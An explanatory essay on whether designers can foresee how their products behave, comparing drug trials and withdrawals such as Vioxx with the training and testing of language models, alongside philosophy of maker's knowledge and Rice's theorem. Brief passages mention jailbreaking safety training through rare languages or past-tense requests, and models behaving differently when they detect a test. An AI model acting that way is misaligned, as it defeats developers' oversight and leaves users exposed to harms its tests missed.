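# Does designing a system let its builders foresee its behaviour? Evidence from drugs and AI models

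## What it would mean for a builder to foresee behaviour

Foreseeing a system's behaviour means predicting, before its release, what it will do in use. Engineers can often do this well for a bridge or a kitchen appliance. For a new medicine or a large AI model, it is less clear how well anyone can do it, or whether its designers can do it better than others. Drugs are a useful comparison because companies design many of them for a known purpose and test them for years before sale, and health authorities have collected reports of their harms since the 1960s.

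Most people start by assuming that the designer knows how a product works. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, the language-model researcher Sean Trott gives the example of a toaster oven. Trott does not know exactly how one works, but assumes that someone does. Many people seem to assume something similar about AI. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. A third of them believed that programmers had written rules for how a chatbot should write, and 45% believed that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Frequent users were more likely than non-users to know that chatbots learn to write from huge amounts of text, but 44% of regular users still believed that chatbots look up answers in a database. If either belief were true, developers could predict a chatbot's answers by reading the rules or the database. The survey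 did not ask whether developers can predict what their products will do, so this evidence is indirect.

If designers can foresee what their products will do, a regulator can largely accept their statements about safety and do less checking before release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not rely on drug companies in this way. Its own teams examine all the data a company submits before deciding on approval, as FDA's *The Drug Development Process* explains. For AI, there is no established way to validate a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. More therefore depends on the developer's word, even though 59% of the 5,119 American adults in a Pew survey distrusted companies on AI. In the same survey, reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans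 now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% distrusted the government to regulate it.

### Four things a builder may know

A builder can know what a system is for. A drug company knows which disease it wants to treat, and an AI developer knows that it wants an accurate and helpful assistant. These builders know what they intend, but the product may not match it.

A builder can also know how it made the system, which for a drug means the chemical synthesis and for a model means the data, training method and final settings. Trott points out that OpenAI's employees presumably know these details for ChatGPT, though the knowledge is spread over many people and the public does not have it.

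A builder also has private records, meaning test results, usage logs and complaints that outsiders don't have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some of the information that AI developers often keep private, including safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests.

Finally, a builder may know what the system will do in use, and only this knowledge is foresight. It is privileged foresight only if the builder predicts better than informed outsiders could, and does so because it designed the system. One test would be to give the complete file to a competent outsider, such as a rival firm's chemist or a regulator's statistician, and ask both the outsider and the builder for predictions. If the outsider predicts as well as the builder, the builder's advantage was its access to the file. Having designed the system is a plausible reason for any advantage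 that remains.

Builders seldom hand over everything, so their record of successful predictions usually mixes the two advantages. They call for different policies, though. A government can order a company to disclose its test results, and outsiders can then check its claims. It cannot order a company to disclose a designer's feel for the product, if there is such a thing. (Philosophers have long argued over whether making something gives its maker special knowledge of it.)

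### How companies make drugs and language models

A drug usually starts with a target, the protein or other molecule in the body that the drug is meant to act on. Researchers screen large numbers of compounds for ones that interact with the target, then run laboratory and animal experiments to find the best candidate. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* puts the average length of this discovery stage at about six years. Further laboratory and animal testing follows, to answer basic questions about safety. Human trials then run in three phases, for which FDA's *Step 3* gives typical figures:

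| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Tolerable dose and acute side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Early signs of benefit, more safety data | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Proof of benefit, most of the safety data | About 25–30% |

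Multiplying those shares together shows that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs entering phase 1 get through phase 3, though their developers had picked all 100 as promising. Some drugs are dropped for commercial reasons, so the figure is only a rough measure of how often developers are surprised, but it shows that a company can take little for granted from a drug's design and animal data.

A company whose drug succeeds in testing then applies for approval. The FDA long expected two large controlled trials. In February 2026, its leaders announced that it would by default require one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). Former senior officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

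A language model begins as a network of simple mathematical operations governed by billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. In pretraining, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

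Further training turns the result into a usable product. Developers train it on chosen examples and reward it for answers that people prefer and for correct solutions to problems with checkable answers. They typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Before release, they also run evaluations, which test what the model can do, including whether it has dangerous abilities, and how it tends to behave. They add components such as content filters and a chat interface, release the system, and keep monitoring and updating it.

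A programmer writing ordinary software specifies its behaviour line by line. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* contrasts language models with Microsoft Word, which it describes as doing precisely what its engineers built it to do. All large programs have bugs, Word included, but a programmer can find the lines responsible and rewrite them. The developer of a language model chooses the data, the structure of the network and the training objective, and the training process produces the behaviour, so there are no such lines to rewrite. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have no idea how to choose good parameter values in advance, and reading every value after training does not let them predict how the model will answer a new prompt.

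The training objective is also an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, because predicting the next word only partly overlaps with giving people accurate, useful answers. Later safety training can fail to carry over to unfamiliar inputs. Users have sometimes got round it by writing in a language rare in the training data, or by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

A chemist can know the full structure of a candidate drug, and most of the uncertainty is about the body it will enter. An AI developer, by contrast, can list every parameter of a model and still be unsure what the model itself will do, in addition to being unsure about its users.

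People in the field often say that language models are "grown, not made". Martin Wattenberg, a language-model researcher at Harvard, compares the work to raising a tomato plant, which a gardener waters and weeds without knowing how it works. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that outsiders are often surprised and alarmed to learn that developers do not understand their own creations.

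The slogan is too strong if taken literally. Engineers know what they train a model to do, how they train it, and the exact arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Some researchers go further and regard the problem of interpreting these models as more or less solved; one reviewer told Trott that no more research into their mechanisms was needed. Trott disagrees, pointing out that models acquire abilities nobody explicitly trained into them and that researchers often cannot say which parameters produce which behaviour. Trott's summary, which is plainer than the metaphor and I think does not need it, is that engineers know what they train a model to do, but not always why it also does other things.

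People who compare AI development to gardening tend to overlook that a gardener can predict what a tomato plant will produce without being able to explain how it grows. A developer could likewise be good at predicting a model's behaviour but poor at explaining its mechanism. Admissions like Amodei's therefore do not settle whether developers can foresee what their models will do.

### Unforeseen behaviour and discounted warnings

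Pharmacovigilance is the work of detecting, assessing, understanding and preventing the harms of medicines in use. *Drug safety* (Rawson, 2016) recounts that many countries set up agencies to monitor drugs after the thalidomide disaster of 1961. This monitoring is needed because trials cover a relatively small number of selected people for a short time, while some side effects emerge only over long periods or in people who also have other diseases (WHO, *Regulation and Prequalification*).

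A harm that emerges after release may be one that nobody foresaw, or it may follow a discounted warning, a sign of trouble that someone noticed beforehand and the builder set aside. FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) gives companies separate advice for the two situations. If animal data or the effects of related drugs suggest a problem, the company should test for that specific problem. Because nobody can predict every important risk, the company should also keep revising its safety checks as it gains experience. Even after rigorous testing, FDA expects some risks to become apparent only when tens of thousands or millions of patients take the drug.

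Suppose an animal study finds liver damage and the company decides that the result does not apply to humans. If patients later suffer liver damage, the company had the information it needed but misjudged it, and an outside reviewer with the same file might have judged better. If the animal studies and trials had contained no hint of the problem, a reviewer could not have helped, and only monitoring patients could have revealed it.

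Hindsight makes it hard to tell whether someone foresaw a harm or only worried about it. After a serious harm, investigators can search years of internal messages, and they will often find somebody who was worried. To judge this fairly, they need to know how specific the worry was and how many equally confident worries came to nothing. Outsiders rarely have the records to count the worries that came to nothing.

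### What a clean test record can rule out

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) warned fellow surgeons not to assume that a harm has zero risk because it never appeared in testing. They recommended the rule of three, from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. If a harm is absent from *n* independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. They advised using the rule when *n* is above 30.

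The derivation is short. If the harm has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers a particular harm, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take it, up to about 1,000 of them could suffer that harm without contradicting the trial results, though the true number may be much lower, even zero.

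Regulators build this limitation into their standards. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline that European, Japanese and American regulators share, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. Under it, regulators do not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. The guideline recommends about 1,500 patients in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. By the rule of three, if none of the 1,500 patients has a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. For a harm that takes a year to appear, only the 100 long-term patients count, so the limit rises to 3 in 100, which is also the guideline's figure.

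AI developers can run far more tests, but their products also get far more use. If a harmful behaviour never occurs in 100,000 test conversations, the upper limit on its rate is 3 in 100,000, which allows up to 30,000 cases in a billion real conversations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counted almost a billion users of general-purpose AI, so a billion conversations is only about one per user. To bring the limit down to one case in a billion conversations, the developer would need three billion test conversations in which the behaviour never occurs.

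Anyone who knows the number of tests and the result can do this calculation, so the builder's only advantage is access to the records. Knowledge of the design would have to add something this calculation doesn't, such as a good reason to think that a harm is much rarer than 3/*n*, or a correct guess about where to look for it.

The rule also holds only if the tests are independent and the test sample resembles real use. Drug trials fail the second condition when they leave out people who will later take the medicine. In AI testing, 100,000 slight variations on a few hundred prompts provide much less information than 100,000 separate conversations. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for failures, may find more of them than random sampling would, but it does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter them. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and can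 behave differently in the two. If they do, even a very large number of tests without a failure may be weak evidence of how they will behave after release. Some developers try to make tests more like real use by replaying past user conversations with an unreleased model.

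## Does making a thing give knowledge of it

In 1710 the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico wrote that "the true and the made are convertible", meaning that knowing a thing and having made it are equivalent. If Vico was right, builders understand their products in a way nobody else can. Schummer (2021), in *Knowing-through-Making in Chemistry and Biology*, traces the idea back another 1,700 years or so, to the Jewish philosopher Philo of Alexandria. Philo used it to argue that humans can never have first-hand knowledge of nature, because they did not witness its creation. Vico used it mainly to support an approach to history, which humans do make.

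Schummer separates a strong version of the principle from a weak one. In the strong version, nobody can know a thing without having made it. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote an example on his office blackboard: "What I cannot create, I do not understand". Schummer objects that this would rule out any understanding of galaxies. In the weak version, making things is one way to gain some kinds of knowledge, in some fields and under some conditions.

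Neither version gives builders privileged foresight. On the strong version, only the maker can know a thing, but making it doesn't guarantee that knowledge. The weak version says that making a thing gives the maker some knowledge of it, but outsiders can get the same knowledge by other means. Privileged foresight would require Vico's full principle, that making is both necessary and sufficient for knowing, which Schummer thinks is hard to defend.

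In everyday life, making something gives people some knowledge of it. Floridi (2016), in *What a maker's knowledge could be*, gives the example of Alice, who puts two spoons of sugar in Bob's coffee. Alice knows that the coffee is sweet without tasting it, but Bob has to taste it or ask. Once Bob has tasted it, they hold the same information and differ only in how they can justify it. A third person, Carol, only receives a message from Bob, so she holds the information too but has no justification of her own. A regulator who has only a company's account of how it made a product is in much the same position as Carol.

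Alice's knowledge is also limited to the one fact she brought about, and Floridi assumes that she succeeded. If the sugar bowl contained salt, she would be wrong. Even if she is right about the sugar, she cannot predict from that alone whether Bob will finish the cup or lie awake afterwards.

### Thomasson's guarantee for makers

The philosopher Amie Thomasson makes a more ambitious claim, that makers cannot be massively wrong about the kind of thing they create. The argument in Thomasson (2003), in *Realism and Human Kinds*, runs roughly as follows:

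1. To make a cup, a person must intend to make a cup.
2. To intend this, the person needs a substantive idea of what a cup is, including the features that would count as success.
3. The resulting object is a cup only if the intention largely succeeds.
4. Every cup therefore largely fits its maker's idea of a cup, so that idea cannot be massively wrong.

Thomasson illustrates the second step with an inventor who claims to be making a "whitzool" and, when asked what that is, answers "One of these". Such a person is only messing around. For the third step, she imagines a potter whose clay flies off the wheel. That potter has not made a cup, but one who leaves a gap in the base has still made a cup, though a bad one.

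People can be wrong about natural kinds. Those who treated whales as fish were wrong because what a whale is does not depend on anyone's idea of it. An inventor, by contrast, decides what counts as an example of the new kind. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, explains Thomasson's view by comparing the inventor to a parent, who cannot be wrong about the name they have just given their child.

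Thomasson limits the guarantee. It covers only makers, so users may be entirely mistaken. It is weaker for loosely defined kinds such as keys, which have changed from cut metal to plastic hotel cards. Nobody can be certain of being a maker, either. In a thought experiment that Thomasson takes from the philosopher James Nelson, pencils are really alien monitoring devices, and the aliens have tricked people into thinking that humans make pencils for writing. Thomasson replies that these people are not wrong about something they made, because the aliens made the pencils.

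Philosophers still disagree about how far a maker's intention determines what an artifact is. In *Artifacts and Mind-Dependence*, Juvshik (2021) defends the premise that an artifact of a given kind must come from a successful intention to make one. Others have looked for cases where an inventor makes something new but is badly wrong about what it is.

### Caroline and the sofa

*Against Artifactual Epistemic Privilege* (Verdejo, 2014) offers such a case. In it, a community is just like ours except that nobody has ever thought of a sofa. Caroline then has the idea of a seat that is bigger than an armchair and more comfortable than a bench. She draws designs and, after months of work, builds one, which she calls a "sofa". The work ruins her health. Just before dying, she leaves a note on the sofa: "This is a sofa. It is made or meant for sitting."

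Verdejo then describes two ways the story could continue. In one, people believe the note, and sofas soon fill the community's living rooms. In the other, the people who find the object decide after long debate that, despite the note, it is a work of art or a religious object, and they put it in a museum. A school of artists makes copies for exhibition, many of which would collapse if anyone sat on them. Verdejo calls these objects "safos" and concludes that Caroline made the first one. She believed it was for sitting, so she was substantially wrong about what sort of thing she had invented.

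Verdejo assumes anti-individualism, the view that a person's concepts depend partly on their physical and social surroundings. The philosopher Tyler Burge made the standard case for it in 1979, with a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although doctors use the word only for diseases of the joints. According to Burge, the patient has a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about a private concept, because his community's usage helps determine which concept he has. Caroline's second community contains safos and no sofas, so on this view her concept was of a safo all along. Verdejo can therefore reject the reply most readers will want to give, that Caroline made a sofa and her community misunderstood it.

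Verdejo agrees that Caroline still knows something about safos, such as their shape and suitable materials. But he points out that anyone who can think about safos at all must know some such features, so this knowledge does not give makers a special privilege.

A defender could also say that inventors stipulate what their inventions are. If Caroline rejects her community's authority over the word, the community's usage no longer determines her concept. But she could do the same for things she did not make, so this freedom is not special to makers. If stipulation were enough, creation would also be too easy, since a madman could turn a pile of dust into a time machine by declaring it one.

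Verdejo rejects the suggestion that Caroline made a sofa that later became a safo, much as people turn pennies into chess pawns. Verdejo argues that this would let her private intention settle what the object was before anyone else saw it, which anti-individualism denies. Verdejo also gives a reason that does not depend on anti-individualism. Makers normally intend other people to recognise an object and treat it in a certain way, as Thomasson herself stressed in 2014. Nobody treated Caroline's object as a seat, so that part of her intention failed.

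Finally, suppose that Caroline was only in a coma and wakes up years later. Verdejo thinks she would be rationally bound to accept that she had made the first safo and had been mistaken about it. This is the least convincing of the replies. Many people would expect her to insist that the museum was wrong about her sofa, and it is hard to see why that would be irrational unless one already accepts anti-individualism.

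The argument also implies that what Caroline had in mind depended on what strangers did after her death. Verdejo accepts this, arguing that communities have histories, and concedes that a reader may have to choose between anti-individualism and the maker's privilege. The story is good evidence that the two conflict, but it does not show which one to give up.

Whether Caroline made a sofa or a safo matters little for predicting behaviour. She expected people to sit on it either way, and nobody in the second community did.

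### What a thing is and what it will do

Thomasson notes that physical facts may settle many of an artifact's properties, such as its flammability, whatever anyone believes about it. She writes that causal facts about artifacts, such as how the printing press affected religion in Europe, "remain opaque and in need of discovery". She does not claim that makers can foresee such effects. The inventor of the press could be the final authority on what a printing press is without having any idea how it would affect the Church.

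Building behaviour into the definition does not extend the guarantee to a particular thing's behaviour. A company could define a "harmless assistant" as an AI model that never causes harm. It could then be sure that every harmless assistant is harmless, but it would still have to find out whether it had made one. Thomasson's third step similarly protects the maker's idea by excluding failed attempts from the kind, but a maker cannot tell from the idea alone whether a particular attempt has failed.

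Koslicki gives several examples of objects whose effects or uses differ from what their makers intended, and none of the examples depends on anti-individualism. Suppose Alexander Graham Bell intended the telephone as an aid for people with poor hearing, as some philosophers think he did. Users made it a device for talking over long distances. Or suppose somebody invents an amulet to ward off evil spirits, and everyone who copies or wears one shares the inventor's belief. The inventor knows exactly what the amulet is for, but it cannot ward off evil spirits if there are none. Designers of old racing cars made a similar mistake when they relied on a false theory of drag and gave the cars tapered tails to improve their aerodynamics.

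Builders also have a general reason to expect surprises. According to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an artifact's actual character is always much richer than its author intended. A carpenter who plans a table's height and shape also gives it a resonance, a smell and a way of burning. The environmental philosopher Steven Vogel, whose view is described in the encyclopedia's *Artifact* entry, argues that every builder relies on processes they neither designed nor fully understand. The carpenter did not design the wood or the chemistry of the glue. Vogel concludes that there is always a gap between what builders intend and what follows from their work.

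This gap can be tiny for a table, because people have long used wood and glue and know how they behave. Carpenters predict a table's behaviour well because of that experience, and a customer who had studied enough tables could predict it about as well.

### What chemists learn by making a substance

Chemistry is a better test than carpentry, since chemists regularly make substances that have never existed before. Anyone who succeeds in making a thing learns that it can be made and how to make it, but Schummer excludes this knowledge as trivial. It may be valuable in a laboratory or a factory, but making has to teach something more to count as a method of science.

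Suppose a chemist combines substance X with a reagent R and obtains a new substance, Y:

X + R → Y

The chemist now has a recipe for Y, which is trivial knowledge in Schummer's sense. The chemist has also learned how the starting material, X, reacts with R, which is not trivial. But the chemist still doesn't know how Y will react with other substances, and Schummer argues that the only way to study such reactions experimentally is to carry them out.

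Making a substance can also reveal its structure. Before modern instruments, chemists would guess a natural compound's molecular structure and then build the compound in small steps from known ingredients, using reactions whose effect on structure they understood. If the product matched the natural substance, this supported the guess. In 1874 the chemist Wilhelm Körner established a related method for telling apart ring-shaped compounds with the same chemical formula. Schummer illustrates it with the three forms of xylene. All three have the same atoms, including two methyl groups (one carbon and three hydrogen atoms each) attached to a ring of six carbon atoms, but the groups sit in different places. Adding chlorine replaces one of the ring's hydrogen atoms, and the number of different products gives the answer:

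| Position of the two methyl groups | Possible products with one chlorine atom |
|---|---|
| Opposite each other | 1 |
| Next to each other | 2 |
| One place apart | 3 |

Making does give this knowledge, but chemists can now get most of it without making anything. Since the middle of the twentieth century, spectroscopy and similar techniques have let them determine a molecule's structure from a sample. A rival company's chemist can therefore learn the structure of a drug without having invented it. The chemist and the drug's inventor would both still have to test what it does in a body.

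Making a thing can also support prediction by testing the theory behind its design. Schummer discusses biologists who want to build an organism from a synthetic genome. Many of them assume that a genome divides into parts that work independently. Building a living organism on that assumption would give them evidence for it, and they could then use the theory to predict what other genomes would do. However, Schummer warns that they would have to put the genome into an existing cell, and that the cell's other components, which they did not design, might be essential to the result. If the theory held up, other biologists could also read it and make the same predictions.

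### Machines that surprise their programmers

Programmers seem better able than chemists to foresee how their creations will behave, because they write the rules that a machine will follow. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything but could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

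People have often taken Lovelace's remark to mean that a computer cannot surprise its programmer. Alan Turing answered this in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), reporting that machines frequently surprised him, largely because he worked out what to expect from them in a hurry and made mistakes. Turing thought that the belief that machines cannot surprise us rested on a false assumption, that a mind immediately sees all the consequences of a fact it learns. Lovelace's remark does not depend on this assumption, because a person can know how to order every step without knowing what the result will be.

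Someone can write a program, even a very short one, without knowing what it will do. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until the result is 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and reaches 9,232 along the way. The rule's author specified every step, but would have had to work through them, or have someone else do so, to learn this. Anyone else who could read the rule could find out just as quickly.

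Turing expected the difficulty to grow with machines that learn. He wrote that the teacher of such a machine would often be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it, but might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

Ten years later, an early learning program prompted an argument about this in the journal *Science*. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a program that improved at draughts (checkers) by playing. In 1959 he reported that such a program could learn to play better than its author within 8 or 10 hours of machine time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener took this as a warning. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he allowed that people might in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but said they might understand it too slowly. A fast machine could finish a task, and do irreversible damage, before its operators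 worked out what it was doing. Wiener concluded that they had better be sure the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

Samuel published a refutation in the same journal that year. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he argued, are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Even a program that rewrites its own rules does so only because somebody told it how.

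The two were largely arguing about different things. Samuel denied that machines have a will of their own, while Wiener warned that people may be too slow to work out the consequences of their instructions. Samuel could be right about where his program's behaviour came from and still be unable to predict it. For example, if he could have worked out the program's moves during a game, he could have played as well as it did.

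Samuel could still predict that the program would probably beat him, and he could have learned this by watching it play. Someone can be confident about who will win a game without being able to predict the next move. Which kind of prediction a builder offers matters for safety, because a program that usually wins can still make a disastrous move.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a result in the theory of computation that may seem to settle the question. He proved that no general method can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property. "Behaviour" here means which outputs the program gives for which inputs. The theorem covers every such property that some programs have and others lack.

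The proof builds on Turing's 1936 discovery that no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish running. Suppose somebody had a perfect checker for whether a program ever prints a certain forbidden message. For any program P, they could write a new program that runs P silently and prints the message if P finishes. Checking the new program would then reveal whether P finishes. Since P could be any program, the checker would do what Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

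The proof applies to builders as much as to outsiders, because the imagined checker fails even when it has the program's complete code.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it leaves open whether any particular program can be predicted. Many are easy to predict, such as one that ignores its input and prints "hello". Programmers can also restrict themselves to designs whose important properties they can prove. This gives them a real advantage over an outsider, who has to take the finished program as it is. Once they publish the proof, however, anyone competent can check it.

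The theorem also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. A language model with a maximum length for its prompts and answers has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could test them all. But if the model's vocabulary has 100,000 word pieces, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, possible prompts of just 100 pieces. That is too many for developers to check, whether or not Rice's theorem applies.

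## Four ways designed drugs have surprised their designers

A drug company cannot test a drug on every possible patient, just as an AI developer cannot try every possible prompt, but the company can have good reason to expect the drug to work. In rational drug design, researchers choose a molecule because it acts on a biological target they think drives a disease.

Drug designers expect a molecule to act on its target, and they expect that action to help the patient. Chemists can check the first expectation in a test tube and later in patients' blood. The second depends on a theory about the body, which can be wrong even when the molecule acts as designed.

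Pelacarsen is a recent example. It lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle that genetic studies had long linked to heart disease. Its trial enrolled 8,323 patients with cardiovascular disease and high levels of the particle (Campbell, *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*, 2026). The drug cut those levels by an average of 78% (American Heart Association, *Lp(a) HORIZON trial*, 2026), but it did not significantly reduce the combined number of heart attacks, strokes, cardiovascular deaths and urgent coronary procedures.

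Designers usually know even less about side effects. Some come from the drug acting on its intended target (on-target effects) and others from it acting on something else (off-target effects). *Systematic Analysis of the Associations between Adverse Drug Reactions and Pathways* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2015) reports statistical links between 284 kinds of side effect and pathways, the chains of signals and chemical reactions that drugs disturb. Of these side effects, 78% were linked to more than one pathway. Some of the links may be coincidences, but the result suggests that a designer who follows a single chain from target to disease will miss much of what the drug does.

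The five drugs below are well known because they surprised people. They show several ways a prediction from design can fail, but they can't show how often this happens, because they were chosen for their surprises. Withdrawal rates are a better guide to the frequency.

### When the target has other jobs

Chemists at Pfizer's laboratories in Sandwich, England, developed sildenafil in the late 1980s to treat angina, the chest pain people feel when their heart muscle gets too little blood. They designed it to block PDE5, an enzyme that breaks down a chemical messenger called cyclic GMP. Cyclic GMP relaxes the muscle in blood vessel walls, so blocking PDE5 should let it build up and widen the vessels that supply the heart.

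Sildenafil blocked PDE5 as intended, but it did little for angina in early trials. It also wore off quickly and caused a sharp drop in blood pressure in people who took it with nitrates, a standard angina medicine. In a ten-day study in 1992, some of the healthy male volunteers reported erections. Ian Osterloh, who led the clinical work, later recalled that nobody at Pfizer thought much of this at first. The effect appeared only after several days of doses, and Osterloh doubted that anyone would take a drug for erections days in advance.

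The erections were an on-target effect. Cyclic GMP also relaxes muscle in the penis, and PDE5 breaks it down there too. University researchers were working out this biology at about the same time, and in 1992 the urologist Jacob Rajfer and colleagues reported that nitric oxide, which triggers the production of cyclic GMP, relaxes this tissue. Anyone who knew Pfizer's target and this research could have predicted the side effect, and designing the molecule gave Pfizer's chemists no special advantage in predicting it.

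Pfizer then tested sildenafil for impotence. In a trial of 329 men published in 1998, 69% of attempts at intercourse succeeded on sildenafil, compared with 22% on placebo. The FDA approved it that year as Viagra. The drug briefly gave some users' vision a blue tinge, an off-target effect that occurs because sildenafil also weakly blocks PDE6, a related enzyme in the eye.

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, is a much more serious case. Ordinary anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 helps to produce pain and inflammation, while COX-1 helps to protect the stomach lining, so these painkillers can cause ulcers and bleeding. Daniel Simmons of Brigham Young University announced the discovery of COX-2 in 1991, and Merck soon joined a race to find a drug that would block it alone, as Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008)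 recounts. Researchers found candidates by screening large numbers of compounds. The enzymes' structures later showed why some of these were selective for COX-2. The channel into COX-2 has a side pocket that COX-1 lacks, which makes room for bulkier molecules.

COX-2 also helps to make prostacyclin in blood vessels. Prostacyclin makes platelets, the cell fragments that start blood clots, less likely to clump together. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clumping. Aspirin protects the heart by reducing thromboxane. Rofecoxib reduces prostacyclin but not thromboxane, so it could make clots more likely.

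### What people knew about rofecoxib before its approval

Scientists inside and outside Merck raised this possibility before the drug went on sale. The epidemiologist Psaty (2004) told a US Senate committee that Merck scientists had hypothesised in November 1996 that patients on rofecoxib would have higher rates of heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like drug. This was a fairly mild worry, because it required only that rofecoxib lack aspirin's protective effect.

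Garret FitzGerald, a pharmacologist at the University of Pennsylvania, found evidence that rofecoxib might cause heart attacks, as well as failing to prevent them. In a study that Merck sponsored in 1996 and 1997, the drug roughly halved the amount of breakdown products of prostacyclin, which helps prevent blood clots, in healthy volunteers' urine. According to Psaty, Merck's scientists knew of such evidence by April 1998.

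*What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) describes how Merck officials tried to soften the academic researchers' interpretation. At Merck's request, the researchers replaced a statement that rofecoxib had decreased the body's production of prostacyclin with one that COX-2 "may play a role" in that production. Krumholz and colleagues had taken part in lawsuits on behalf of people suing Merck, so they had access to internal documents but were not neutral. Prospect reports that Merck followed up the finding without FitzGerald, and that both Merck and a competitor dismissed his suggestion that they examine the risks.

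The trials Merck submitted for approval could not show whether rofecoxib raised the risk of cardiovascular events such as heart attacks and strokes. They included 3,629 patients on rofecoxib, but only about 750 had taken the lower doses, 12.5 or 25 mg a day, for more than a year. In the six-week studies, 12 of 1,631 patients on rofecoxib had a cardiovascular event, against 1 of 412 on placebo. Psaty calls this threefold difference a basis for concern, especially given what scientists knew about COX-2 and clotting. Alone, it was weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time if the drug had no effect.

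The FDA's medical reviewer noticed the difference and wrote that a larger database was needed to find out whether the risk was real. The agency approved rofecoxib anyway in May 1999.

### What happened in VIGOR and APPROVe

Merck had started a larger trial, VIGOR, in January 1999 to show that rofecoxib was easier on the stomach than naproxen. In the trial, 4,047 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and 4,029 took naproxen, for an average of eight months. The investigators excluded people who took aspirin or had recently had heart trouble, and did not initially choose cardiovascular events as a safety outcome.

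APPROVe, which began enrolling patients in February 2000, tested whether rofecoxib could stop benign bowel tumours from coming back. In this trial 1,287 patients took 25 mg a day and 1,299 took a placebo. Psaty gives the following rates for the two trials, in events per 100 patients per year:

| Trial | Outcome | Rofecoxib | Comparison group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR (against naproxen) | Major stomach and gut events | 2.1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
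| VIGOR | Cardiovascular deaths, heart attacks and strokes | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| VIGOR | Heart attacks only | 0.74 | 0.15 | 4.9 |
| APPROVe (against placebo) | Heart attacks and strokes | 1.08 | 0.48 | 2.3 |

Rofecoxib spared the stomach, as its designers had predicted. Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 patients for a year with rofecoxib instead of naproxen would lead to 24 fewer stomach and gut events and 6 more heart attacks. Patients usually recover fully from the stomach and gut events, whereas about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal.

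Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and that rofecoxib had not caused any. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not directly rule this out. Psaty thought the explanation highly unlikely because naproxen's effect would have had to be enormous. Merck's scientists had assumed in 1996 that aspirin cuts heart attacks by 25 to 30%. If naproxen did the same, patients on a drug with no effect on the heart would have at most about 1.4 times as many heart attacks as patients on naproxen:

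1 ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 1.4

To produce a fivefold difference by itself, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks. VIGOR's patients had only 24 heart attacks, 20 on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen, so the true ratio could have been far below five, though it was unlikely to be as low as 1.4. The FDA had the full data, but doctors who read the journal article saw only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on rofecoxib. Prospect notes that the article stayed uncorrected until after Merck withdrew the drug.

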